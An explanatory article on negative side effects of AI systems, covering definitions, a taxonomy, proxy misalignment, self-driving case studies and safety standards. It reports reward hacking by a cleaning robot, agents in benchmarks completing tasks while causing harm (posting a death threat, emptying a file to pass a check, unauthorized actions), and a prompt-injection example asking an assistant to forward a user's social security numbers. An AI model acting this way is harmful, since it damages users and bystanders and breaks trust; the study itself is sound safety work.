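# How negative side effects affect the safety and reliability of deployed AI systems

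## What is a negative side effect, and how does it differ from failing at the task?

A negative side effect is an unwanted change that an AI system causes while it carries out its assigned task. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) gives the common example of a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, but drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks the people on the pavement. The car has not malfunctioned, and it gets its passenger across town. Its designers built it to minimise travel time, and by that measure driving fast through the puddle is the right choice.

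Researchers in planning and machine learning call a system like this an *agent*, whether it is a car, a robot or a program. Its *objective* is the goal its designers or users give it, in this case a short trip. Designers usually write the objective as a *reward*, a number for the agent to maximize, or as a cost for it to minimize. An *action* is something the agent can do at a given moment, such as driving the next stretch fast or slowly. The *model of the environment* is the agent's representation of the world and of what its actions do there (which streets join, how long each one takes), and it is always incomplete. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent may meet. An optimal policy collects the most reward on average, but the agent can only calculate that average from its model.

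*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) simulates the puddle problem with a car crossing a 15-by-15 grid. The car loses 1 point for each cell it crosses at high speed and 2 for each cell at low speed, and driving over a puddle at high speed splashes water. Suppose a ten-cell route has one puddle with a pedestrian beside it. The car loses 10 points if it drives fast all the way and 11 if it slows down for the puddle, so the optimal policy is to drive fast and splash the pedestrian. The researchers set a penalty of 10 for a splash near a pedestrian and 5 for any other splash, but the car starts out without knowing these penalties. The simulation's description of each situation already includes whether there is a puddle and whether a pedestrian is nearby, so better cameras would not change the car's behavior. It splashes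 the pedestrian because its reward gives it no reason to slow down.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classifies accidents by where the design went wrong. Sometimes the designer knows the right objective but can't practically check it often enough. Sometimes the objective is right but the learning process or training data is inadequate, as when a robot that learned to clean offices starts work on a factory floor. The robot's case is an example of *distributional shift*, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which people use it. Side effects belong in a third category, wrong objectives, because the harm would occur even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

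Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but that penalty wouldn't stop the robot from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls or anything else in the room. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives a system no reason to avoid disturbing the rest. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the current state of a room or a street often reflects what people want, and a disturbance moves it away from that.

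### Which changes count, and who decides

Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones when the agent operates in the open world, outside the controlled conditions of a laboratory or simulator. Their 2022 paper adds the word "unmodeled", which excludes harms that the designers foresaw and built into the model. The paper's formal definition gives the probability N(ζ, E) that the side effect occurs when the agent follows a trajectory ζ (the sequence of situations and actions it goes through) in an environment E. The same drive by a car can have a high N on a wet street and an N of zero on a dry one, so inspecting the car alone can't reveal the side effect.

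*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect much more broadly, as any change, welcome or not, that results from a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The paper works in symbolic planning, where a situation is a list of true facts, so side effects can be identified mechanically by comparing the lists before and after the plan. A fact that has become true without being part of the goal is a side effect, and so is the loss of any fact that used to be true. For example, a robot that finishes its job with a screwdriver still in its gripper has caused a side effect, which may help the robot with its next job but is a nuisance to everybody else who needs the screwdriver.

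This first version counts only changes to the *state*, meaning the situation as the model represents it. The simulated car's state doesn't include whether a pedestrian is wet, so the splash from the puddle wouldn't count as a side effect. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) fixes this by defining side effects as changes in the real world, since a plan can have effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict.

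A definition also has to say which side effects are negative. In the 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the size of the penalty depends on how much the user tolerates. This works well enough for a robot that dirties its owner's rug, but badly for a car that splashes pedestrians as it drives through a puddle, because the passenger stays dry. Amodei and colleagues come closer to a good definition by calling side effects a proxy for negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on outsiders. They add that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

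Klassen and colleagues similarly count a side effect as negative if it stops another agent from reaching a goal it could have reached before. In their example, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil cuts a beaver and a raccoon off from all three of their possible goals. If the truck cleans up some of the oil as it goes, it still arrives and the animals lose only one goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead ask whether the system can still do other tasks later in the same environment. Neither test requires anyone to list in advance the things a system shouldn't break, such as vases. But both would often miss harms like splashing a pedestrian, who can usually still walk to work. Klassen and colleagues mention a variant that would catch some of these harms by also counting goals that become harder to reach.

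Companies that build software agents (AI models that act on computer systems through commands and tools) use the term more loosely. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and passing work to another agent as side effects, and adds that even generating text may use up the user's time and money. Users often want these effects; someone who tells an assistant to book flights wants it to spend the money. OpenAI therefore asks its models to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and to agree with the user beforehand on which are acceptable. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2022) extends the term further, to unintended changes in what people or other agents know or believe.

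Researchers probably won't settle the definition soon. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a set of test environments for side effects, notes that a full account would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, and instead uses a rough measure that matches intuition. The 2021 definition is the most practical one for deployed systems. It defines a negative side effect as an undesired effect of a system's actions that occurs in addition to the effects its designers or users intended. It is the most practical provided that "undesired" includes effects that bystanders don't want, as well as those that users don't want.

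### Seven ways in which side effects vary

A splash and a broken vase both fit that definition but need quite different responses. Saisubramanian and colleagues sort side effects by seven properties. Most of the examples here are theirs.

| Property | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild to safety-critical | A splash from a puddle is a nuisance; a car that misses a construction worker's hand signal may kill someone |
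| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the effect | A painter can cover marks on a wall; nobody can unbreak a vase |
| Avoidability | Whether the agent can do its task without the effect | If every road to the destination has puddles, the car can't avoid them |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that dirties rugs as it pushes boxes does so constantly in a building full of rugs |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A robot that slips while pushing a box scratches the wall one time in five |
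| Observability | Whether the agent can detect the effect | A robot may register the scratch fully, partly or not at all |
| Exclusivity | Whether the effect stops the task | A dirty rug does not keep the box from arriving; a car that halts for birds in the road does not arrive |

Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects are moderately severe, bad enough to need attention but not so bad that a company would suspend its service. This is plausible but remains a conjecture. The group keeps a public collection of cases from news stories and research papers, Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, which records what happened, where and when. Such a collection can show that an effect occurs, but not how often, because nobody knows how many hours the systems ran without incident.

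In the 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect avoidable if some policy completes the task with N(ζ, E) = 0 on every trajectory that the policy can produce. A policy that leaves even a tiny chance of a splash does not meet this condition, but a very inefficient policy can. If a robot can keep a rug clean only by taking ten times as long to deliver its box, the dirt counts as avoidable, even though the owner might well prefer a dirty rug to the delay.

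An agent may observe a side effect without knowing that it is bad. A robot may detect the scratch it has just made on a wall but have no information that people mind scratches, so it will keep making them. The simulated car is in much the same position with the puddle and the pedestrian. If a person marks certain actions as bad, the agent may only need to detect the conditions that lead to harm. An agent that has to work out for itself which effects are bad needs far more general knowledge of the world.

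Exclusivity, or whether a side effect prevents the system from completing its task, matters most for telling a side effect from a failure. Somebody usually notices an effect that stops the task because, for example, a box or passenger doesn't arrive. But if the system completes the task despite the effect, people checking for completion have no reason to look further. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that effects that don't stop the task are typically difficult to identify at design time, and that most research on avoiding side effects is about them.

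### Other things that go wrong

*Reward hacking* is the problem most similar to a negative side effect. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes it as introducing or exploiting errors in the reward function to get more reward. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the difference with an office-cleaning robot. If the robot knocks over and breaks a vase because that is the faster way to clean, the broken vase is a side effect of getting the office clean. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes and switches off its own camera, it has hacked its reward and left the office dirty. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the work got done, but a failure can be both. Amodei and colleagues also imagine a robot whose reward depends on how much cleaning fluid it uses, and which pours bleach down the drain. This fakes the work and also does damage outside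 the task.

A component fault is easier to distinguish from a negative side effect. When a brake line leaks or a sensor fails, a part no longer works as designed, and a mechanic can replace it. The puddle car has no such part. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude system failures from their survey, probably for this or a similar reason, and they also exclude deliberate attacks.

OpenAI gives an example of an attack in which a user pastes an article into a chat and asks for a summary, but the article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward whatever turns up to an outside address. If the assistant complied, it would leak private data while doing its job, which looks like a side effect. But unlike an accidental side effect, the leak is the work of someone who intended it and would write a different line if the first stopped working.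 NIST, the US standards agency, likewise treats resistance to attack as a matter of security, a separate characteristic from safety and reliability, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

Side effects are harder to distinguish from misaligned goals. A system is misaligned when its objective conflicts with what people value. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that a negative side effect is not always evidence of misalignment. They accept that misaligned systems are more likely to cause side effects, but hold that side effects also occur when users share the system's objective. In Boston, self-driving cars instructed not to run into obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move out of the street. Any passenger would want the car to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. The developers later added it. Saisubramanian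 and colleagues also point out that some side effects are unavoidable. If a user learns about such an effect, accepts it and keeps the system as it is, they see no real conflict of values.

The two papers mostly describe different gaps, though the claim that a good objective is not enough seems to contradict Amodei and colleagues, who classed side effects as a problem of wrong objectives. The puddle car's reward has no penalty for splashing. In the seagull example, the car's model of what its actions do leaves out birds that fly off when a car creeps towards them. Correcting the reward would not have added that fact, so the example supports the claim that a good objective is not enough. The argument from acceptance is weaker because it only works where the people who accept the harm are also the ones who suffer it.

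### A narrow use and a broad use

Another difficulty with the seagull example is that the cars stopped. A car that can't proceed is failing at its task, so it is odd to call that a *side* effect of driving. The literature uses the term in two ways.

In the narrow sense, a negative side effect occurs when a system succeeds at its task but harms something else, as in the puddle, vase and rug examples. The 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues uses this sense but covers only effects that are not safety-critical and that always follow from certain actions in certain situations. Its results therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence about fatal accidents.

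Broadly defined, a side effect is any harm that the system's model did not account for, including harm that follows when the system fails to perceive something. The 2021 survey uses the term this way when it lists a car that misses a construction worker's hand signal. Responding to such signals is part of driving, so in the narrow sense the car has driven badly. The same is true of a robot vacuum that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust. Saisubramanian and colleagues also suggest that bias and weak security could count as serious side effects when they result from an incomplete objective. Used this broadly, the term covers a large share of everything that can go wrong with an AI system, so calling a failure a side effect explains little about it.

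A weakness of the narrow use is that it depends on how the task was worded. If a car splashes a pedestrian, the splash is a side effect when the task is to deliver the passenger quickly, but a failure when the task is to deliver the passenger quickly without splashing anyone. Whenever a developer discovers a side effect and writes a rule against it, the next occurrence counts as a failure, even though the harm is the same. The narrow use is still more informative than the broad one because it picks out the harms that a check on the task itself will miss. But it would exclude some of the most serious events on real roads, so the cases in later sections are labeled narrow or broad.

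How much a side effect matters depends on what it does to safety and reliability, which neither label describes. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Reliability is how dependably a system performs its required function under stated conditions over a stated time. The definitions that NIST takes from an international standard attach conditions to both. Engineers who have tested the puddle car only on dry roads can truthfully report that it was safe and reliable under those conditions, without covering what happens when it rains.

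## Why do systems cause side effects that testing did not reveal?

Engineers who think of puddles can test whether their car splashes water in the rain, but they can't deliberately test for an effect that nobody has thought of. The people who write a car's model and objective often write its tests too, so all three can share the same oversight. Saisubramanian and colleagues list three reasons why an agent may not know its side effects in advance: the effects are hard to identify beforehand, the agent may work in a setting unlike the one where its developers tested it, and people's preferences are hard to write down. An effect that nobody identified can be missing from the model, the objective or both, and fixing only one of them won't prevent it.

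### What the model leaves out

Designers normally include in a model what the task requires. For the box-pushing robot in the 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the model covers the moves the robot can make, where each move takes it and how long the trip lasts. It leaves out what a box does to a rug, because that doesn't affect the delivery time.

More careful designers would account for the rug but still miss other things, because nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to work as expected. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. Driving to the end of a street works only if the street isn't flooded, no delivery truck has double-parked, no police officer is holding back the traffic, and so on. Nobody can list every consequence of an action either, which is called the ramification problem. The same drive may splash a pedestrian, wake a baby or hold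 up the bus behind.

Designers also leave out things they know about, because a more detailed model takes more computation. Each yes-or-no fact added to a model can double the number of situations the agent has to plan for, so ten extra facts can multiply that number by 1,024.

### What the objective leaves out

Now suppose that the car's map does show the puddles. The car can take a wet route in 10 minutes or a dry one in 11, and the wet route always causes one splash. If the objective counts only time, the car takes the wet route. To change that, a designer has to put a price on a splash, say *p* minutes:

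- cost of the wet route = 10 + *p*
- cost of the dry route = 11

The car takes the dry route only if the penalty per splash, *p*, is greater than 1 minute. With a penalty of half a minute, the wet route totals 10.5 minutes and the car still drives through the puddle, but with a penalty of 2 minutes the total is 12 and the car goes around. If a pedestrian is standing beside the puddle on only one trip in five, and only those splashes count, the expected total for the wet route is 10 + 0.2*p*, so the penalty has to exceed 5 minutes for the car to choose the dry route.

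A penalty for splashing has no effect if the car's model doesn't include puddles. The car then predicts zero splashes on both routes and takes the wet one, even if the penalty is 1,000 minutes per splash. A test that scores trips only on duration and collisions won't reveal that the penalty or the puddles are missing, because the wet route scores better.

People would also disagree about how long a delay is acceptable to avoid splashing a pedestrian. A passenger who is running late might accept half a minute, while a pedestrian on the way to a job interview might think an hour is justified. A developer who tests the car on colleagues learns only which side effects those colleagues will tolerate.

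Klassen and colleagues describe six ways in which a person might give a system an incomplete goal. The person may not think of a vase in the robot's path, or may not know that the model has a term for it. The person may misunderstand the model's terms, such as which objects count as "small". The model may have no term for the effect, or may wrongly represent it as impossible. An untrained user may never mention the vase because another human would know to avoid it. Klassen and colleagues think some of these mistakes may become more common as software learns models from data, because people who build a model by hand have to think about the part of the world it describes.

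### Why stronger optimization can make things worse

A better planner can cause more side effects because it is better at optimizing whatever objective its designers gave it, even if that objective ignores side effects. For example, if a stronger route planner finds a faster, 9-minute route through three puddles, a car that minimizes only travel time will switch to it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions the damage has no limit. They describe the world by *L* attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits how much of everything the world can hold at once, so the attributes eventually compete. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The person gives a robot a *proxy*, a simplified objective that rises with each of the attributes it covers but covers fewer than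 *L* of them, and never changes it. The robot then pushes the proxy as high as it will go. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the robot settles in a state where some omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute a little frees resources, which the robot can spend on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy rises, so the robot had not reached its maximum. If the robot settles anywhere, every omitted attribute must be at its floor.
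2. This may be harmless if the floors are high. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition which means, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded).
3. Pick any level *u*. Because the set is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy score. The robot can beat that score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute, provided that the attribute's floor is low enough.
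4. The robot's maximum therefore lies outside the set, and the person ends up with less than *u*. This works for any *u*, however low, as long as the floor is low enough.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and quality, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero.

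| Stage | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimized | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimized | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the proxy covers things the designer does want. In a short trial that ended at the middle row, the system would look good on both measures. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls, so a company that watches only the proxy will see steady improvement.

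Several of the assumptions do not hold for a car. A trip ends, and once the car has found the fastest route, soaking more pedestrians would not make the trip shorter. There is also a limit to how wet a pedestrian can get, so the worst outcome is not very bad. Some harms can be avoided without slowing the trip, as when a wet route and a dry route take equally long.

Companies also revise their objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revisions can keep utility rising for a while if each new proxy covers the attributes that matter most at that moment, the robot doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. They also show that the problem disappears if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, but that is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The theorem fits a recommendation system that runs for years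 much better than it fits a taxi ride. For cars, it is a reason to distrust a rising score, but not a way to predict how much harm a particular car will do.

### New places and new users

The self-driving company nuTonomy started testing on public roads in Singapore in 2016 and in Boston in January 2017. After about 100 miles of driving around a Boston industrial park, its cars had trouble with seagulls. Jalopnik's *Fahckin' Seagulls Menace Boston's Self-Driving Cars* quotes the company's chief executive, Karl Iagnemma, who told the Boston Globe that a car can often ignore one bird but that a flock "looks like a big object". The cars had not encountered such flocks in Singapore, according to The Drive's *NuTonomy’s Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks*.

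Accounts of how the cars behaved differ. The Globe reported that they slowed down as they approached, the birds flew off and the cars drove on, much as a human driver would. Engineers fed the software images of birds so that it could better predict what would happen next. Bloomberg's version, which Oil & Gas 360 reprinted, agrees with Saisubramanian and colleagues that the quiet electric cars didn't bother the gulls, so engineers programmed the cars to creep forward. The Globe's and Bloomberg's versions may both be true, since the cars could have lacked both a way to recognize a flock and the information that birds usually move when a car edges closer. A stalled car is a side effect only in the broad sense, but the case is a good example of distributional shift, because nuTonomy had already tested for months in a city where the problem didn't come up.

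Moving a system even across town can expose problems that earlier testing did not reveal. In April 2017, Boston allowed nuTonomy's self-driving cars to leave an industrial park and drive in most of the surrounding Seaport district. nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report Second Quarter 2017* (2017) attributes most of that quarter's technical challenges to the larger area, which had bridges, unfamiliar traffic signals and double-parked trucks. nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report 1st Quarter 2018* (2018) compares the company's sites in Boston and Singapore with its partner Aptiv's sites in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh. The sites differed in traffic-light patterns, the number of cyclists and how people double-park. Las Vegas prohibits stopping on the roadway to pick up passengers, so a pickup that is routine elsewhere would break the rules there.

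Weather also affects which problems testing reveals. Between spring 2017 and winter 2018, nuTonomy's list of situations in which a safety driver took over grew from five to eight, and the additions included flooded roads and snowbanks. The company reported no collisions in either quarter and told its drivers to err on the side of caution, so the additions don't show that the cars would have caused harm. Quartz reports that Google sent cars to Washington state in February 2015 to find rain, because California was in a drought. The puddle problem would have been easy to miss in California that year.

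Saisubramanian and colleagues also list cultural differences between developers and users as a cause. They report that robot vacuums catching the hair of people lying on the floor became a known problem only after the product reached Asia. This is a difference in habits rather than preferences, since people everywhere would object to a vacuum cleaner grabbing their hair. The developers had apparently not allowed for customers who sleep on the floor. Differences in preferences are probably harder to discover, because two households can live in the same way and still disagree about whether a slightly dirty rug matters.

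### Simulators and software updates

Developers can run far more trips in a simulator than on a road, which helps them find rare effects. If a side effect occurs on one trip in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it won't occur in 1,000 test trips, but about a 95% chance that it will occur at least once in 30,000. This works only if the simulator can produce the effect. Designers build simulators too, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, so a simulator has the same kinds of gaps as any other model. If simulated water doesn't splash, a billion simulated trips will produce no splashes, and developers may take this as strong evidence that the car is harmless.

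Software updates can cause side effects that earlier tests did not reveal, because those tests covered only what the old version did. Suppose a car's old software wrongly estimated that a route with puddles would take 12 minutes, so it always chose a dry route that took 11. An update corrects the estimate to 10 minutes, and the car starts taking the wet route and splashing pedestrians. The update changed nothing about how the software handles puddles, and the old test results were accurate for the old version.

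Repairs carry the same risk. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that redesigning a system's reward may make it worse at its task or introduce new risks, so developers have to evaluate the system exhaustively before they redeploy it. For the seagull repair, a company should test how its cars respond to a crouching child in the road before it lets them creep toward birds.

### Do more capable models solve the problem?

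Some of these gaps would close if systems knew more about the world. The language models behind today's software agents can explain why people dislike getting splashed or having their vases broken. In 2022, Klassen and colleagues saw some promise in this because a general-purpose model may be able to represent a broken vase even if the user never mentions one. But an agent that knows an effect is bad may still not check for it before acting, and recent evidence suggests that agents often fail to check.

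*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks that tend to go wrong if an agent pursues the goal without considering the context. In one task, the user asks the agent to copy the text of a file into a comment on somebody's post, and the file contains a death threat. The agent posts it, though it would have refused if the user had typed the threat into the request. In another, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files with a setting that opens them to everyone on the computer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, but still applied the insecure one.

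On average, the models set out to pursue the goal blindly in 80.8% of the tasks. When the researchers added an instruction to pause before each step and reflect on the context, the rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. The instruction contained no new facts about the files, so the models probably already had much of the knowledge they needed. But it also told them to consider safety and privacy, so some of the drop may instead reflect a change in priorities.

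Greater skill made some of these failures worse. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, set out on an undesired course in 88.8% of tasks and completed it in 17.7%. The more capable o4-mini set out on one at a similar rate, 86.6%, but completed it in 57.7%.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may be more careful. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 150 coding tasks, with one hidden test for the requested work and another for a particular harm. In one task, the user wants a script that merges two files and doesn't merge the same content again on a second run. An agent met this requirement by emptying the second file. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the requested work but caused the harm in 72.0% of tasks, compared with 56.2% for the newer Claude Opus 5. The rate was 53.7% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference well within the margin of error.

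These rates are much higher than they would be in everyday work, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker model had already caused the harm. For the same reason, the benchmark can't measure how much the stronger models have improved on the weaker ones. But greater capability hasn't removed the problem, since the stronger models still caused the harm in more than half of the tasks.

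*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers more ordinary office work, with 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks that each contain a trap. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized action with side effects. The rate varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that were about equally good at the tasks, so skill did not guarantee caution. Ambiguous requests led to violations most often, in 38.8% of runs, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other traps. General knowledge is little help with such requests. If a user has two colleagues called Alex, the agent has to check or ask which one should get the email.

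## When does a side effect become a safety or reliability failure?

A self-driving car that gets every passenger across town on time is reliable, even if it splashes a pedestrian on every trip. Its reliability depends only on what the designers required of it, and they didn't require it to avoid splashing pedestrians. A car that doesn't leave the garage in wet weather is unreliable, even though it splashes no one.

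In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that engineers often confuse safety with reliability. She calls a system reliable if it keeps meeting its specified requirements and safe if it causes no accidents, which she defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that always produces its chemicals on schedule but leaks toxins into the neighborhood is reliable but unsafe.

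Leveson distinguishes between a system's *requirements*, which come from its mission, and the *constraints* on how it may carry out that mission. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison the neighbors. A negative side effect in the narrow sense occurs when a system meets its requirements but violates a constraint. In the puddle example, nobody had written the constraint down.

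Improving either safety or reliability can make the other worse. If engineers program a self-driving car to stop whenever it can't reliably identify what is ahead, it will hit fewer things but finish fewer trips. Leveson describes this as a choice between retreating to a safe state and continuing the task at greater risk. But the choice is this simple only if the system has somewhere harmless to stop. Stopping a robot in a fenced-off part of a factory probably endangers nobody, but a car that stops on a busy road may cause a crash or block an ambulance.

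### Why testing each part is not enough

Accidents can happen even if every part of a system works. Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs normally produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software's engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so testing either one against those requirements would not have revealed the problem.

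Similarly, an engineer could test a self-driving car's camera, planner and brakes separately and find nothing wrong, even if the car splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles. Whether it splashes someone depends on how those parts work together and on who is standing beside the road.

In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is less safe in the mall. She also describes guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. Component tests can find broken components, but passing them all doesn't show that the whole system is safe.

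Based on hundreds of accident reports, Leveson says that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Testing software against its requirements can't reveal that the requirements are wrong. However, "virtually all" is less informative than it sounds, because after almost any accident an investigator can name a requirement that would have prevented it. Accident reports also leave out the accidents that ordinary testing prevented.

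### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard that covers harm caused by cars in which nothing is broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in hardware and software, and is based on the assumption that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended. ISO 21448 drops that assumption for systems that depend on sensing their surroundings.

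The standard's term for the underlying weakness is *functional insufficiency*. It may be an insufficiency of specification, where the designers specified the wrong behavior or left out the right one, or a performance insufficiency, where the technology isn't good enough at what they specified. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing, which might leave a car unable to recognize a construction worker in yellow as a person. The weakness does no harm until the car encounters such a worker. That encounter is a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behavior.

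Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, apply the standard to a car that a person drives from a distance over a radio link. Many designs make such a car brake to a standstill if the link drops. The accident would unfold as follows:

1. The radio link drops, which is the triggering condition.
2. The car brakes hard, as its designers specified. This is the hazardous behavior.
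3. Another car is following closely, and its driver had no way to expect the stop. The combination is a hazardous event.
4. The second car hits the first, and people in both may be hurt.

Nobody can guarantee a radio link, so the designers should have specified a response to a lost connection that is safe in traffic. Brettin and colleagues therefore treat the hazard as an insufficiency of specification rather than an ordinary fault. They simulated it from about 186,000 starting situations taken from drone recordings of a straight city street. Depending on how they modeled the following driver, 8% to 9% of the situations ended in a collision if that driver took one second to react, and 49% to 73% if the driver took two. When the front car braked half as hard, the two-second figure fell to between 19% and 35%, but the longer stopping distance makes that car more likely to hit something ahead.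 The simulation doesn't include how often links drop or how often somebody is following closely, so these percentages are not crash rates for real roads.

### Shrinking the unknown

Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers try to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Discovering a hazardous scenario does not make the car safer unless they then change the design or restrict where it drives.

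Developers can automate part of the search for hazardous scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a method that tests a vehicle's navigation software in simulated layouts with features such as clutter, narrow passages and blocked views. If the software breaks a safety limit, the program flags the layout as an unknown hazardous scenario. The method can find layouts that no engineer would have thought of, but only if the software breaks a limit that engineers have already defined.

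Another problem, according to Koopman and Widen, is that the remaining hazards may be very numerous and individually very rare. Suppose a car faces 10,000 hazards, each occurring once in 100 million trips. Together they cause one event per 10,000 trips. If engineers find and fix ten of them, the total falls by only 0.1%.

The standard also requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through its example of an automatic braking system that sometimes brakes for nothing. The system is acceptable if it does so no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If *M* is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

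*B* = *M* / *A*

With made-up figures of 10 billion km and 5,000 collisions, *B* is 2 million km. If false braking occurred randomly and independently, on average once every 2 million km, the chance of seeing none in 6 million km would be e⁻³, or about 5%. A company whose test cars drive 6 million km without one false stop can therefore be about 95% confident that the system meets the target.

Betschinske and colleagues report that the same approach would require an infeasible amount of driving for highly automated cars. They found no alternative that could fully replace road tests. Engineers also have to do the calculation separately for each hazardous behavior, so they can't do it for a side effect that nobody has listed.

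### What the standard leaves out

The scope of ISO 21448 includes foreseeable misuse and remote staff whose advice affects a car's decisions. It excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and faults covered by the older standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles in series production, so it doesn't cover a cleaning robot or a software agent. ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025.

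Many side effects of cars also fall outside the standard. According to Betschinske and colleagues, engineers can set a behavior aside if every hazard it creates is either harmless or generally controllable by the people involved. The standard takes its definition of harm from ISO 26262, which counts only injury and damage to people's health. An ordinary splash is therefore just a nuisance, although one that makes a cyclist fall would count. Crushing a bicycle with nobody on it doesn't count as harm, and neither does losing data.

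Other definitions are broader. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, includes damage to property and the environment. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, includes both of these and injuries to animals. Lost data may not fit either definition unless it counts as property, but Leveson counts major losses of information.

A car that blocks an ambulance is harder to classify. The patient may suffer a physical injury, so the definition of harm doesn't clearly exclude this case. But Koopman and Widen point out that the standard generally assumes that losses come from crashes, and an engineer looking for crashes may never consider a parked car. They propose counting any adverse outcome as a loss, including costs to society. This would catch more side effects, but could also give engineers more to analyze than they could ever finish. Koopman and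 Widen accept that developers can't assess every effect on a whole city in advance, so they suggest simple rules instead, such as leaving the traffic lanes whenever a fire truck with its siren on is nearby.

### Five routes from side effect to failure

A side effect most obviously becomes a safety failure when it directly causes injury or damage. Suppose the puddle car splashes water into a cyclist's face, and the cyclist swerves into a parked van. The side effect is now a safety failure, even though the car still completes its trip as reliably as before.

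A system can also obstruct someone else's safety work. Suppose a driverless car stops because it can't tell whether it may pass a double-parked truck. An ambulance gets stuck behind it and reaches a patient four minutes late. The car hasn't hit anyone, and its log may record the event only as a cautious stop.

Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that some side effects may reduce a system's ability to complete future tasks. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates by lines painted on the floor might wear away a little paint on each trip. It could deliver every box for six months and then start getting lost. This is a reliability failure even if nobody is hurt, and a week-long test would probably miss it.

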